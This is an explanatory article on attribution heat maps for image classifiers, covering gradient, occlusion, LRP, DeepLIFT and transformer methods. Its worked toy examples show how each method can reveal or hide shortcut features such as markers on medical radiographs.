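# Attribution heat maps for image classifiers and their use in finding shortcuts in medical images

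## What an attribution map is, and what a shortcut is

An attribution map gives each pixel or region of an image a number for how much it contributed to a chosen output of an image classifier. Researchers usually display the map as a heat map, a coloured overlay that commonly uses red for areas that raised the output and blue for areas that lowered it. The maps have two main uses in medical imaging. Doctors can use them to see which part of a scan led to a prediction, and developers can use them to look for shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the diagnosis in the training images but is not a sign of disease, such as a hospital's marker or the border of the film. Different methods measure different things, so how much a bright region proves about the model depends on the method.

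### From pixels to a class score

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one number per class, the class score. A classifier for chest radiographs might have one score for pneumonia and another for pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung. A last step turns the scores into probabilities, often with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials for all classes. Attribution methods often start from the score instead, because the probability of a class can rise when only the scores of other classes fall. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gave this reason for using scores to generate images typical of a class.

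Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks. A convolutional layer holds a set of small filters, each a grid of learned weights. The layer slides each filter across its input and, at each position, multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. The results from one filter form a grid called a feature map, which has large values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. In a typical network, described in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), the first layer passes 96 filters of 7 × 7 pixels over a colour image of 224 × 224. Pooling then keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which leaves 96 feature maps of 55 × 55 values. The last convolutional stage leaves 256 maps of only 6 × 6 values, which can show only roughly where in the image a pattern occurs.

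A rectified linear unit (ReLU) between layers applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear step like this, the whole stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. The ReLU also matters for attribution because, when its input is negative, a small change in that input doesn't change the ReLU's output.

The gradient of a class score is a list of slopes, one per pixel. Each slope is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes slightly and all others stay fixed. Backpropagation, an algorithm also used in training, computes the whole list in one pass, working backwards layer by layer from the output.

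Studies of medical classifiers commonly report accuracy as the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC does not show which features the classifier used to rank the cases. If a marker appears on every sick patient's film in a test set and on no healthy patient's, a classifier that detects only the marker has an AUROC of 1.

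### Attribution and its simplest methods

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution formally. Given a network F, an input x = (x1, ..., xn) and a reference input x', an attribution is a vector (a1, ..., an) in which ai is the contribution of xi to F(x). The reference input, which many papers call the baseline, stands for "no information". Sundararajan, Taly and Yan justify using one on the grounds that people assign blame to a cause by comparison with the case in which it is absent. For object recognition, they use a black image. An attribution is therefore specific to one image and one output. The same radiograph has one map for pneumonia and another for effusion, and neither describes the classifier as a whole.

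The definition does not specify what "contribution" means. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that there are as many unknowns as pixels but only one prediction, so infinitely many vectors fit. Method designers narrow the choice by adding conditions. A popular one is completeness, which requires the attributions to add up to the model's output, or to the difference between its outputs on the image and on the reference image. Many vectors still satisfy this condition, so two respectable methods can produce different maps for the same image and model.

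Simonyan and colleagues proposed the plain gradient as an attribution map. In a linear model, the class score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, so the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the gradient. The map shows the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel, using the largest of the three channel values for a colour image. Taking absolute values removes the sign, so evidence for the class and evidence against it look the same.

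Zeiler and Fergus used deconvolution, a method related to the gradient. It sends a signal from an activation back to the pixels, but at each ReLU it discards the signal if it is negative, whether or not the ReLU was active in the forward pass. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) combined this rule with the ordinary gradient's rule to create guided backpropagation, which discards the signal if it is negative or if the ReLU was inactive.

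Gradient times input keeps the sign of each slope and multiplies it by the pixel's value. For a linear model without a constant term, the products sum exactly to the score. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) points out that the method implicitly uses a reference image in which every pixel is zero. A pixel whose value is zero therefore gets an attribution of zero, however steep its slope.

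Occlusion calculates attributions without using slopes. The attribution of a patch is the output on the intact image minus the output with the patch covered. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply, and if a ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball". Occlusion is the simplest example of an intervention test, in which the experimenter changes a suspected feature and measures the change in output.

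This method is direct but slow, because each patch needs its own run of the network. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) mentions perturbation methods that take hours for a single image. The same paper shows one picture under grey squares of several sizes, and the map concentrates on the main subject only when the squares are large. The score may also drop because the network never saw images with grey squares in training, which is why *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review, mentions filling the hole with plausible generated content instead.

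### Sensitivity, contribution and the site of disease

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at". This phrase conflates three questions: where a small change would alter the score most, how much each pixel's actual value added to the score, and where the disease is in the image.

Ancona and colleagues use an investment example to distinguish sensitivity from contribution. Capital after ten years equals 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. An extra dollar should go into the second, because its slope is 10. But if the first investment was $100,000 and the second $1,000, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second for only $10,000 (the paper prints $1,000 here, which is inconsistent with its own total). The second investment has the larger slope, but the first contributes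 more. Plain gradients give the slopes, while gradient times input and occlusion are meant to estimate the contributions.

Neither ranking has to match the site of disease, even when the model works perfectly. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two numbers. The first is the quantity of interest plus a disturbance, and the second is the disturbance alone, so the best linear model subtracts the second from the first. The numbers could be two pixels of a radiograph, one on a lesion and one on empty film, with the exposure of the film as the disturbance. If the lesion's signal is 1 and the exposure is 0.5, the pixels hold 1.5 and 0.5, and the model returns 1. Gradient times input assigns 1.5 to the lesion pixel and −0.5 to the empty one, and the two slopes are equal in size. A map that marks the empty pixel correctly shows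 that the model uses it, in this case to cancel the exposure, but is wrong as a guide to where the lesion is.

Simonyan and colleagues expected pixels with large gradients to lie on the object, and they tested this in a 2013 competition for drawing boxes around objects. They derived boxes from their maps with the help of a colour segmentation step and had an error rate of 46.4%. The winner, which had learned from marked object locations, had an error rate of 29.9%. An error rate of 46.4% is respectable for a network trained only on labels. It also includes images that the network misclassified, so it doesn't measure the quality of the maps alone.

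Localisation is how well a map matches a region that an expert has marked, while faithfulness is how well it matches what the model really used. The two can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a photograph of a butterfly on a leaf where the attributions fall partly on the leaf, since the surroundings may also contribute to the prediction. Ancona and colleagues warn that people favour maps that match their own expectations over maps closer to the network's behaviour. This bias is a serious problem for anyone looking for shortcuts. If a model uses the laterality marker, the letter on a radiograph that shows the patient's left or right side, a faithful map has to highlight an area outside the lung and will therefore score badly on localisation.

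### Correlation, decodable information and reliance

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In its example, a small network was trained on drawings in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new drawings with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned location instead of shape. At least three rules fitted the original data (shape, location and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and no test on data of the same kind could have shown which one the network had learned. People expect the network to use shape, but nothing in the data marks shape as the right rule.

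The rule a classifier is meant to learn is usually clearer in medicine. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) describes shortcut learning as the use of correlations that are predictive in the training data but have no causal relation to the target task. For example, one classifier recognised horses by a source tag on the photographs, and shortcuts have also been found in radiograph models for COVID-19. Finding a suspicious feature is not enough to establish a shortcut, because three different facts can be mistaken for each other.

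A spurious correlation is a property of a dataset, whether or not anyone trains a network on it. For example, most photographs of cows show grass. Geirhos and colleagues call such a pattern a shortcut opportunity. A network trained on the photographs may or may not learn to use it.

Information can be decodable from images or from what a network computes from them. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020), networks trained to recognise a patient's sex from a radiograph did so with nearly perfect AUROC in three datasets, so a disease classifier could exploit that information. A stricter check tests the disease classifier itself. Researchers freeze the trained network, replace its last layer and train the new layer to predict, say, race from the same internal features. An earlier study successfully predicted race this way and concluded that disease models probably use racial cues in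 their decisions.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) object in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* that success in this test is necessary for reliance but not sufficient. The new last layer learns its own weights, and the original layer may have given the same features no weight. Suppose a network has two internal features, one that tracks the disease and one that tracks sex. If the layer that predicts disease gives them weights of 1 and 0, sex can still be decoded perfectly but has no effect on the diagnosis. Zeiler and Fergus found something similar in a photograph of a car. The strongest feature in the fifth layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel.

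A trained model relies on a feature if its output changes when that feature changes and the rest of the image stays the same. In the sense that matters for patients, a shortcut is a spuriously correlated feature on which the model relies. Müller and Berens trained classifiers on handwritten digits, chest radiographs and retinal scans in which a second attribute (for the radiographs, the patient's sex) was correlated with the label, and found that reliance depended on the degree of confounding in the training data. The strength of a correlation therefore makes reliance more or less likely, and an audit of the dataset can raise the suspicion of a shortcut but cannot confirm or rule one out.

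An attribution map is more direct evidence of what a network relies on than a dataset audit is, because it is computed from the trained network. However, it only identifies a region of the image, and a region can have several properties that the network might use. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, the heat map of a network that estimated whether a patient was 60 or older was bright around joints and bones, which the paper takes as a suggestion that the network used bone density. That may well be right, but the same region would also have been bright if the network had used the shape of the bones or wear in the joints.

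### A classifier with two pixels

A map can also be dark where the model has a shortcut. The smallest example needs two pixels, a lesion pixel x1 and a marker pixel x2, each 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The classifier is

f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2).

Shrikumar and colleagues use this same function to criticise earlier methods. Its scores are as follows.

| Lesion x1 | Marker x2 | Score f |
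|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Either feature alone gives the full score. A healthy patient whose film carries the marker gets a score of 1, so the shortcut is real and harmful.

A sick patient with the marker has x1 = x2 = 1, so the input to the ReLU is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 and its output is 0. A slight change in either pixel leaves the input negative, so both slopes are 0, and gradient times input is also 0 for both. Covering the marker gives 1 − ReLU(1 − 1 − 0) = 1, the same score as before, and covering the lesion does the same, so occlusion also gives 0 for both. All three maps are blank even though the score is at its maximum.

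This condition is called saturation, meaning that the output no longer changes when an input it depends on changes slightly. At fainter values, x1 = x2 = 0.3, the score is 0.6 and both slopes are 1. Gradient times input and occlusion each give 0.3 per pixel, and these values correctly sum to the score. The function is the same in both cases, but the maps fail when the evidence is abundant.

For occlusion, the cause is redundancy, since either pixel alone keeps the score at 1. Covering both lowers the score from 1 to 0 but does not show which of them mattered. Adding the marker to an image with neither feature shows that the marker matters, because the score rises from 0 to 1 with no lesion present.

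This redundancy is a realistic worry when the spurious correlation is strong. Suppose that every sick patient in the training set has both the lesion and the marker, and every healthy patient has neither. On such data, a classifier that uses only the lesion has an AUROC of 1, and so do a classifier that uses only the marker and the function f. The simple maps work for the marker-only classifier, giving the marker an attribution of 1 and the lesion 0. For f they are blank, even though a marker on a healthy patient's film causes the same false positive in both models. Completeness would rule out the blank map, because the attributions for f must sum to 1 when the empty image is the reference. However, it does not determine how much of that 1 goes to the marker.

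## Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) builds completeness into the calculation of the map. It starts from the class score and shares it out backwards through the network, one layer at a time, until the shares reach the pixels, keeping the total fixed throughout. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method and called these shares relevance. Positive relevance is evidence for the class, and negative relevance is evidence against it. A map takes only about as long as one backward pass, so researchers can compute maps for thousands of images. Spectral relevance analysis, which groups the maps of a whole dataset, depends on this speed.

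### Conservation

In the forward pass, neuron j receives an activation xi from each neuron i in the layer below and multiplies it by a weight wij. The product zij = xi · wij is the contribution of i to j. Neuron j adds these contributions and a constant bias bj to get the sum zj, then applies an activation function such as ReLU to zj to get its own activation.

LRP runs in the opposite direction under three constraints. The relevance of the output neuron equals the class score f(x). The amounts that a neuron sends to its inputs add up to its own relevance. The relevance of a neuron in a lower layer is the sum of everything it receives from the neurons it feeds. Together these keep the total constant from layer to layer, which is the property that LRP researchers call conservation:

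f(x) = total relevance in the last hidden layer = ... = total relevance of the pixels.

Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints, not an algorithm, and they note that algorithms with different results may satisfy these constraints. Some of these results are useless. Suppose a linear classifier receives contributions of 3 and −2, so its score is 1. Dividing the score in proportion to their absolute sizes gives shares of 0.6 and 0.4. These add up to the score, but the input that lowered it now looks like evidence for the class. Bach and colleagues give a similar counterexample and suggest an extra constraint, under which a larger contribution to a positive sum never receives a smaller share.

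A sensible solution can still produce informative maps. In one experiment, Bach and colleagues trained a classifier to separate image tiles that contained a polygon from tiles with only circles or nothing. The training labels applied to whole tiles and didn't mark where the shapes were, but the map was positive near polygons, weakly negative near circles and close to zero elsewhere. The classifier was a support vector machine using hand-designed image features, so LRP isn't limited to neural networks. The colours extended past the edges of the shapes because one feature could cover a 36 × 36 pixel square.

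### The propagation rules

The basic rule divides the relevance Rj of a neuron in proportion to the contributions:

Ri←j = (zij / zj) · Rj.

Suppose a neuron has input activations 1 and 2, weights 3 and −1, no bias, and a relevance of 1. The inputs contribute 3 and −2, which sum to 1, so dividing the relevance in proportion to the contributions gives the inputs 3 and −2. Both shares are larger in magnitude than the relevance being divided, and they grow as the contributions come closer to cancelling. If the second contribution were −2.999, the sum would be 0.001 and the shares would be 3,000 and −2,999.

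The epsilon rule limits this by moving the denominator away from zero:

Ri←j = zij / (zj + ε · sign(zj)) · Rj.

With ε = 1, the original neuron passes back relevance of 1.5 and −1. These add up to 0.5, and the stabiliser absorbs the other 0.5, so the rule conserves relevance only approximately. Values of ε used in practice are much smaller. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses ε = 0.001, which hardly affects a sum of 1 but would halve the shares of 3,000 and −2,999.

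The gamma rule gives extra weight to positive connections. With wij⁺ = max(0, wij), *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) writes it as

Ri←j = xi · (wij + γ · wij⁺) / [sum over all inputs k of xk · (wkj + γ · wkj⁺)] · Rj.

For γ = 1, the weight of 3 becomes 6 and the weight of −1 stays the same. The modified contributions are 6 and −2, which sum to 4, so the inputs receive relevance scores of 1.5 and −0.5.

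The alpha-beta rule divides the positive and the negative contributions separately:

Ri←j = (α · zij⁺ / zj⁺ − β · zij⁻ / zj⁻) · Rj, with α − β = 1.

Here zij⁺ and zij⁻ are the positive and negative parts of a contribution, and zj⁺ and zj⁻ are their sums. The rule conserves the total if the neuron has contributions of both signs and no bias. Bach and colleagues wrote it with a plus sign and α + β = 1, so the common setting α = 2, β = 1 is α = 2, β = −1 in their notation. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) still uses their convention. Entering α = 2, β = 1 into the older formula by mistake gives the example neuron's inputs 2 and 1, so the total is 3 and the opposing input appears as support.

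| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | −2 | 1 | 5 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Pixels need a rule of their own, because a pixel with the value zero would otherwise receive no relevance, and zero is only a point on a brightness scale. The box rule, which JuliaHub's software documentation lists as common for the first layer, uses the lowest possible pixel value l and the highest possible value h. It replaces the contribution xi · wij with

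xi · wij − l · wij⁺ − h · wij⁻

and then divides the relevance in proportion, as the basic rule does. The effect is to compare a pixel that has a positive weight with the darkest possible pixel, and a pixel that has a negative weight with the brightest. If the two inputs of the example neuron were pixels on a scale from 0 to 3, the terms would be 3 and (2 − 3) · (−1) = 1, and the relevances 0.75 and 0.25. The second pixel lowers the neuron's sum but gets positive relevance, because a brighter pixel there would have lowered it further.

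### What the rules do to the picture

The basic rule often puts large positive and negative values side by side, which makes the maps of deep networks look speckled. The epsilon rule reduces the relevance passed through neurons whose contributions nearly cancel, which removes some of the speckle but also some of the total relevance. The gamma rule favours positive evidence and produces smoother maps. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) recommends α = 2, β = 1 for "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps", but a sharp map can still be unfaithful to the model.

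With α = 1 and β = 0, the map of a positive score has no negative values at all, so a marker that lowers the score for pneumonia cannot appear in blue. (A later proof also showed that such rules can become insensitive to the later layers of the network.) The same setting can highlight something that has no effect. Take a lesion pixel x1, a marker pixel x2 and the score

g = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x2).

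For pixel values of zero or more, g equals x1, the lesion pixel, so changing the marker never changes the score. If both pixels are 1, the hidden neurons have activations of 2 and 1, and g = 1. The basic rule correctly gives 1 to the lesion and 0 to the marker. With α = 1 and β = 0, all the relevance goes to the first hidden neuron, which splits it equally between the two pixels. The marker therefore receives 0.5, and an auditor would suspect a shortcut that doesn't exist. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, warns in general terms that some LRP rules give relevance to inputs with no influence on the output.

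To set the colour scale, Bach and colleagues divide each map by its largest absolute value, so every map has at least one pixel in full colour, however weak the evidence is. They warn that this can produce artefacts in the maps of images that don't contain the class, and suggest dividing by the maximum over a set of images instead.

Practitioners usually combine the rules, often applying the basic or epsilon rule near the output, the gamma or alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers and the box rule at the pixels. *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021), for example, used a preset with the epsilon rule for the fully connected layers, which usually come last in a network, and α = 2, β = 1 for the convolutional ones. Near the output, a rule that discards negative contributions would give two diseases nearly the same map if they share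 their positive evidence and differ only in the evidence against them. Near the pixels, many small positive and negative contributions cancel each other, and favouring the positive ones suppresses the resulting noise.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that such combinations of rules are more faithful in experiments than any single rule. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) objects that users have to adjust the parameters, or mix the rules, for each dataset. This is a weakness in a search for shortcuts, because a user who tunes the rules until the map looks plausible may remove the marker from it. Comparing several rules on one fixed model, as *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) did, helps because any difference between the maps must then come from the rules. A marker that is bright under only one rule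 is weak evidence of a shortcut.

### Gradient times input and the role of the biases

In networks with ReLU units, the basic rule gives exactly the same map as gradient times input. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) proved this in *Not Just A Black Box*. Consider a path from neuron i through neuron j to the output neuron k. The relevance that travels along it is

(xi · wij / xj) · (xj · wjk / xk) · Rk.

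The denominators are activations because an active ReLU outputs its sum unchanged, provided the sum includes the bias. The activation xj cancels, and so does the score xk, because the relevance Rk at the output equals xk. This leaves xi · wij · wjk. The product wij · wjk is the slope of the output along this path, and adding up all paths gives xi times the gradient. Paths through an inactive ReLU add nothing to either result, since its activation and its slope are both zero. In networks with more layers, the additional activations cancel in the same way.

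LRP therefore gives the same result as gradient times input in such a network unless the user chooses another rule. Gradient times input is also more numerically stable, because it never divides by a sum near zero. The two methods differ for curved activation functions, where LRP uses the ratio of a neuron's activation to its summed input and the gradient method uses the slope. At a summed input of 3, the hyperbolic tangent has a slope of about 0.01 but a ratio of about 0.33, so LRP still passes relevance through a nearly saturated neuron.

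Biases are why a map can break completeness even though the rule conserves relevance. Under the basic rule, the inputs of neuron j receive Rj · (1 − bj / zj) in total, and the bias receives the rest. Bach and colleagues' formulas allow for this loss. Counting each bias as an extra neuron with an activation of 1 restores conservation in the equations, but the heat map still omits the biases' share because it shows only the pixels.

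The toy classifier f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) is an extreme case. If the lesion and the marker are both present, the classifier is saturated. The output neuron gets 0 from the ReLU and 1 from its bias, so the whole score is assigned to the bias and the pixels receive (0, 0). The epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta rules give the same result, because they all share relevance in proportion to activation, and the ReLU's activation is 0. The map is blank even when the marker causes a false positive in a healthy patient, because the sum inside the ReLU is then exactly 0.

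At x1 = x2 = 0.3, the pixels' relevances sum to the score, as they did with gradient times input, but only because the relevances of two biases cancel. Layer-wise relevance propagation assigns 1 to the output's bias and −0.4 to the ReLU, then splits the −0.4 into 0.3 for each pixel and −1 for the ReLU's bias.

Bach and colleagues mention that one can also redistribute the biases' relevance over the inputs. If it is split equally, the toy classifier's relevances are (0.5, 0.5) when both features are fully present, which looks reasonable. For a full lesion and a faint marker of 0.2, the score is still 1, but the relevances are (2.5, −1.5), as if the marker were strong evidence against the disease. With no marker, the rule divides by zero. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) warn in *AttnLRP* that if a rule sends relevance to a neuron whose value is zero, the next step may divide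 by that value.

### Batch normalisation

Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers, which at test time multiply each feature map by one fixed number and add another. This step is linear, so the basic rule handles it. The other rules can give different heat maps depending on whether the convolution and the normalisation are treated as one layer or two.

The rule with α = 1 and β = 0 lacks implementation invariance, the property that networks computing the same function have the same maps. The example neuron has a sum of 1. If batch normalisation multiplies this sum by −1 and adds 2, the result is 1 again. The only positive contribution in the normalisation layer is the added 2, so this constant receives all the relevance and the inputs receive (0, 0). If we first merge the two layers, the weights become −3 and 1 and the bias becomes 2. The contributions are then −3, 2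 and 2, and the inputs receive (0, 0.5), although the network still computes the same function.

The usual remedy is to merge each batch normalisation layer with the neighbouring convolutional or fully connected layer before applying LRP. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* tried this, and elsewhere applied the rule of the convolutional layers to the normalisation layers. Anyone who reports an LRP map should therefore state the rules, their parameters and how the software treated the normalisation layers.

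### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each one by a vector. In an attention layer, the new vector of a patch is a weighted average of value vectors computed from all patches. The layer computes the weights by comparing the patch's query vector with the key vectors of all patches, and a softmax makes them sum to 1. Layer normalisation then rescales each vector by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. For a given image, a ReLU network is a chain of weighted sums with fixed weights, whereas a transformer's attention weights and normalisation divisors themselves depend on the image.

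Gradient times input doubles the relevance when an attention weight is multiplied by a value. For example, if a weight of 2 (larger than a real attention weight can be) multiplies a value of 3, the output is 6. The gradient is 3 for the weight and 2 for the value, so gradient times input assigns 6 to each, or 12 in total. Achtibat and colleagues prove that the epsilon rule also doubles the total if it treats each factor in turn as the input.

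Layer normalisation has the opposite effect. It turns both the vector (3, 1) and the vector (6, 2) into (1, −1). Since stretching the input doesn't change the output, the values of gradient times input cancel to almost zero. Achtibat and colleagues note that with common settings a straightforward linear approximation would send about 99% of the relevance to a bias term. Batch normalisation doesn't have this problem at test time because its divisor is a constant.

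The softmax is difficult for LRP because it returns equal weights, not zeros, when all its inputs are zero. Some earlier versions of LRP forced all of the softmax's relevance back onto its inputs. When Achtibat and colleagues tried this on the language model LLaMa 2-7b, relevance values reached magnitudes of 10¹⁵ and the map looked like random noise. Their own rules kept the values between −4 and 4.

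AttnLRP gives each operation its own propagation rule. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) make similar corrections in *LibraGrad*, but by changing the gradient calculation without changing the forward pass.

| Operation | AttnLRP | LibraGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight times value | Half of the relevance to each factor | All to the value; the weight counts as a constant |
| Softmax | Linear approximation whose bias absorbs a part | Nothing passes through |
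| Division in layer normalisation | Relevance passes unchanged | The divisor counts as a constant |
| Smooth activation functions such as GELU | Relevance passes unchanged | The gating factor counts as a constant |

AttnLRP assigns each softmax input xi the relevance xi · (Ri − si · S), where si is the corresponding softmax output, Ri is the relevance arriving at that output, and S is the sum of the relevance arriving at all outputs.

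Treating attention weights as constants can hide shortcuts. Suppose a marker patch influences the queries and keys so that the network attends to a certain part of the lung, but adds nothing to the weighted average of the values. A method that sends all relevance to the values would not highlight the marker, although removing it would change the score. AttnLRP can pass some relevance back through the attention weights to the marker.

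This difference hardly mattered on ordinary photographs in Achtibat and colleagues' test. They covered the most relevant and the least relevant parts of 3,200 images in turn and measured the gap between the two effects on a vision transformer's output. Random maps scored 0.01 and gradient times input scored 0.80. CP-LRP, an older method that holds the attention weights constant, scored 2.53 with the epsilon rule and 6.06 with the gamma rule. The full AttnLRP scored 6.19 with the gamma rule, so nearly all of its improvement over CP-LRP with the epsilon rule came from the gamma rule rather than the new treatment of attention. The researchers add that gamma has to be tuned to the model and the dataset, so the problem of choosing a rule remains.

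Mehri and colleagues found that layer normalisation was the most important obstacle. When they removed their correction for it from one model, the score on a deletion test fell from 71.7 to 49.9, close to the uncorrected method's 48.0. Removing the correction for attention lowered the score only to 65.2. They say the corrections improve gradient methods universally, but on bone radiographs the corrections lowered the score of gradient times input from 25.5 to 21.6. On the same images, AttnLRP scored 22.8 and random maps 15.1. The corrections raised the score of their best method, which sums gradient times input over all layers and biases, from 32.8 to 43.2. The radiograph results come from one transformer and 1,000 images, but they are a reason not to assume that methods rank the same on medical images as on photographs.

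Completeness does not settle which transformer method is better either. With the bias terms included, LibraGrad's attributions sum to the score with an error of 0.0 on all seven models that Mehri and colleagues tested, while AttnLRP had an average error of 13.6. However, AttnLRP is designed to let some biases absorb relevance, so its error is partly intentional.

Later work has extended the rules and made them easier to run. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early versions of LRP for transformers covered only the attention blocks and skipped the fully connected blocks between them. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) identifies positional attribution as missing from earlier versions. Transformers need separate information about where each patch lies, and a network that uses an object's location as a shortcut would depend on that information.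 *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP on the graph of operations that deep learning software already records for computing gradients, so users don't have to write a new version for every architecture. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes attention-aware LRP as the input times a modified gradient, in a single backward pass.

LRP is fast and conserves relevance, but its maps can disagree with intervention tests. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines the disagreement between LRP and leave-one-out, an intervention test like occlusion. If LRP highlights a marker in a radiograph but removing the marker leaves the score unchanged, the map alone is not enough to call the marker a shortcut.

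## DeepLIFT and integrated gradients

Gradient times input and LRP give a blank map for the saturated toy classifier f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) because both use only the network's state on the image itself. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients divide the difference between the class score on the image and the score on a reference image among the pixels. With an all-zero reference image, the toy score rises from 0 to 1 when the lesion and the marker are both present, and both methods assign 0.5 to each pixel. DeepLIFT compares the network's states on the two images neuron by neuron, while integrated gradients averages the gradients over the images in between.

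### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar and colleagues run the network on the image and on the reference image, and record every neuron's activation both times. The difference for neuron x is Δx. DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) divides the difference Δt of an output neuron t among its inputs, under the condition

sum over all inputs i of C(xi, t) = Δt,

where C(xi, t) is the contribution of xi. The paper's name for this condition is summation-to-delta, and it is the same as completeness relative to the reference image.

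Dividing a contribution by the input's difference gives a multiplier, m(x, t) = C(x, t) / Δx. A multiplier resembles a slope, but it covers the whole step from the reference image to the real one. Multipliers combine across layers by a chain rule, just as slopes do:

m(x, t) = sum over the neurons y between x and t of m(x, y) · m(y, t).

One backward pass therefore gives the multipliers of all pixels. Multiplying each by the pixel's own difference gives the map.

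The Linear rule covers weighted sums. The bias cancels in the difference, so the multiplier of each input is its weight. The Rescale rule covers functions with a single input, such as ReLU. That input accounts for the whole change in output, so its multiplier is Δy / Δx. When Δx is close to zero, DeepLIFT uses the derivative instead.

For the toy classifier, write z = 1 − x1 − x2, h = ReLU(z) and f = 1 − h.

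| | z | h | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Image (1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Difference | −2 | −1 | 1 |

The ReLU's output changes by −1 and its input by −2, so its multiplier is 0.5, although its slope at the image is 0. The weighted sums before and after it each have a multiplier of −1, so the product of all three is 0.5. Each pixel has changed by 1 and therefore receives 0.5. On a healthy patient's film with the marker, (0, 1), the ReLU's multiplier is 1, and the marker receives 1. The LRP map was blank for this false positive. For a full lesion and a faint marker of 0.2, DeepLIFT gives the lesion 0.83 and the marker 0.17, whereas LRP with redistributed biases gave them 2.5 and −1.5.

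Comparing with a reference also removes sudden jumps in the attributions. For the function ReLU(x − 10), gradient times input assigns 0 to x at x = 9.9. At x = 10.1, it assigns 10.1 to x and −10 to the bias, although the output has risen only to 0.1. With a reference of zero, DeepLIFT assigns x 0 at x = 9.9 and 0.1 at x = 10.1.

Max pooling is harder to handle. In their 2016 preprint, Shrikumar and colleagues assign the whole change in the output to the largest input. Suppose two inputs are 2 and 1 on the reference image and 0 and 1 on the image being explained. The maximum falls from 2 to 1, but the input that is now largest hasn't changed, so the rule divides −1 by 0. The 2017 paper still lists max operations among its open questions.

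Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the class score instead of the probability, because contributions shrink when the probability saturates. A strong feature that pushes a sigmoid output from 0.5 to nearly 1 gets a contribution of about 0.5, but if a second, equally strong feature is also present, each gets only about 0.25. For softmax classifiers, they also suggest subtracting each pixel's average contribution to all classes. A pixel that raises every class score equally then receives zero, because it doesn't change the diagnosis.

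### When the score needs both features

The Rescale rule can hide a shortcut when a model needs two features at once. The function min(x1, x2) is positive only if pixels x1 and x2 are both positive, and a network can compute it as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2). Suppose x1 is a bright marker with value 3 and x2 is a faint lesion with value 1. The score is then 1.

With an all-zero reference, the ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 1. The marker contributes 3 directly and −3 through the ReLU, or 0 in total. The lesion contributes 1. The map looks like that of a perfect lesion detector, yet removing the marker would lower the score from 1 to min(0, 1) = 0. Rescale assigns the whole score to the smaller input, whether that is the marker or the lesion.

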